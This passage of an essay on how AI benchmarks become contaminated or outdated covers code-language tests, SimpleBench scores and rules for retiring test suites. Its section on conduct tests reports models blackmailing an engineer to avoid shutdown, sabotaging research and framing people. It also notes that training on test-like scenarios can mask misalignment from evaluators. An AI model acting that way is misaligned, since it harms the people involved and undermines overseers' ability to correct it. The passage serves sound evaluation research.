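Some testers hope to avoid the problem by choosing a subject that developers have no reason to train on. This is part of the appeal of esoteric programming languages such as those in EsoLang-Bench. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) call *CangjieBench*, their test of Huawei's more practical but little-used language Cangjie, "contamination-free". But they translated its 248 problems by hand from HumanEval and ClassEval, two public sets of Python problems. Even if the Cangjie solutions are new, a model could remember how to solve the same problems in Python. Huawei, a Chinese company, also develops language models, so at least one developer has a reason to train on Cangjie.

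Commercial interest can lead companies to improve models on languages with little public code. OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*, from October 2026, describes improvements in model performance on COBOL, Fortran and Visual Basic. The Stack v2, a large public collection of code, contains about 200 gigabytes of Python and only 2 of Fortran, but many banks depend on COBOL, and weather forecasters use Fortran. OpenAI says the work was guided by feedback from developers and business customers, who found that coding models often struggled with such languages.

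OpenAI built two tests to measure its progress. In MultiLangBench, a model must write a database engine compatible with SQLite from scratch in each of 20 programming languages. In the other test, it must translate existing COBOL programs into another language without changing what they do. GPT-6 Astra passed an average of 87.4% of the checks in MultiLangBench, according to *OpenAI reports 87.4% MultiLangBench pass rate for GPT-6 Astra* (Daws, 2026).

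That average could hide weak results in the rarest languages, and a database that fails one check in eight isn't reliable enough for a bank. The score also doesn't show how much of the ability came from extra training on these languages and how much from a better model overall. But the project's existence matters more to a tester than the score, because it shows that a leading developer may work on a language that is rare in public code if customers will pay for it.

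Businesses have little use for Brainfuck, so customers are unlikely to ask for it. But developers advertise their benchmark scores, so a well-known test gives them a reason to train on its subject. A model may also do well without that training. ITPro's *‘AI tools are now able to transcend their initial training’* describes a University of Southern California experiment with Idris, an obscure programming language, in which GPT-5 reached 96% after repeated feedback from the compiler, the program that checks and translates the code.

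The assumption that nobody would train on these inputs is a guess about developers' motives, and it becomes less reliable as the test becomes better known. A tester who relies on it should at least repeat the frequency counts before each round of testing.

### Two years of SimpleBench

SimpleBench shows how quickly a test can age. It has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, many of them with a trick. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, a description by an independent research group, notes that the questions aren't especially hard for people to understand. People once had a clear lead:

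| Date | Best model | Model's score (%) | People's score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Not named | Under 50 | "90%+" |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.4 | 83.7 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable | 81.9 | 83.7 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6 | 83.7 |

The last row comes from the website Tabbit's copy of the leaderboard, which also lists GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%. The score for Claude Fable comes from the introduction on the SimpleBench website.

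SimpleBench's human baseline is much less certain than it looks. In 2024, SimpleBench estimated that people could score over 90%, but the measured baseline was 83.7%, based on nine people answering 25 questions each, or 225 answers in all. Treating those answers as independent gives a margin of error of 4.8 points, and differences between people make it wider. Claude Fable's 81.9% and Fable 5.1's 86.6% are therefore both too close to the baseline to show whether people do better or worse than either model. There is also only about one human answer per question, which is too few to identify faulty questions.

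The makers kept the questions private, so models probably didn't improve by finding the answers online. They may have become better at reasoning about everyday situations, or they may have learned to recognize trick questions. A tester could tell these explanations apart by removing the trick from a question. For example, a question might ask how many whole ice cubes are left at two o'clock if Tomasz puts four on a hot stove at noon and two more at one. The answer is zero, but it changes to six if he puts them in a freezer instead. A model that has only learned to treat questions about ice as tricks will get the freezer version wrong.

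### When the test measures conduct

Some test suites measure how a model behaves rather than what it can do. In one, a model acting as an assistant in a fictional company can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studies how to reduce such behaviour in Anthropic's Claude models.

They began by training on the test's own kind of scenario. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that avoided the unethical option. The table shows how often the model still misbehaved, averaged over three tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

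| Training | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|
| None of this kind | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that avoid the unethical option | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that also reason about ethics | 3 |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 1 |

Training on similar dilemmas almost eliminated misbehaviour on these tests but did not reduce it in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment" without making the model much better behaved in general.

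A very different dataset, in which users face an ethical dilemma and the model advises them, produced the same improvement on the tests. It needed only 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million for the largest set of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model also did better on an older version of Anthropic's broader assessment of behaviour. Models trained on different data can therefore have the same test score but behave differently elsewhere.

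The problem is worse for tests of behaviour than for tests of skill. A model that solves a new and difficult equation must have some ability to solve equations, whatever it trained on, but a model can avoid blackmail in a familiar test scenario only because it recognises that kind of scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the two released models that trained on the similar dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations very unlike those dilemmas, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them.

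Fresh scenarios of the same kind won't reveal this difference. If a model behaves well in 300 new blackmail scenarios, its true rate of blackmail in such scenarios is probably below 1%, but the model may still falsify a report or disable a safety check. The tester has to hold back whole kinds of situation, just as someone testing skill holds back whole templates.

Changing surface details can also help keep a published test useful. In one sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Sabotage is no more acceptable under another name, so the gap suggests some of the model's good conduct depended on a familiar detail. Developers can help testers by disclosing when they have trained on scenarios like those in a public suite, as Anthropic did.

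### When to retire a suite

Several signs suggest that a suite is wearing out:

- Scores rise faster on published questions than on held-back ones.
- Models give the original answer to a changed question, or name the test it came from.
- The best models' scores are too close together to rank.
- A score near 100% leaves no room for further improvement.

Fresh questions don't prevent the last two. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists LiveCodeBench as a "legacy" evaluation, along with well-known tests such as GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The firm has also replaced some tests with newer versions, such as Terminal-Bench 4.0. A harder version may separate strong models again, but its questions aren't necessarily less familiar.

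A high score may also depend on the testing rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces figures from the test's organisers, in which the model scored 63%, or 99% with new software connecting it to the games. The tester should therefore settle which rules count before deciding whether a suite is finished.

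It is best to write the retirement rule before publishing the suite. A workable version has three conditions:

1. If a model scores at least 5 points higher on published questions than on held-back ones of equal difficulty, and the confidence interval excludes zero, stop using its published score as evidence about unfamiliar inputs.
2. If the best model's confidence interval reaches the highest score the answer key allows, stop using the suite to compare leading models. With 3% of the keys wrong, that limit is about 97%.
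3. If a developer has trained a model on scenarios made to resemble a conduct suite, don't use that suite as evidence of the model's general conduct.

The tester can publish retired questions so that other people can check the answers. Developers can keep running them to catch new faults, since a model whose score drops from 97% to 80% on old questions probably has a problem. Retired questions can also serve as the familiar originals for the next set of variants.
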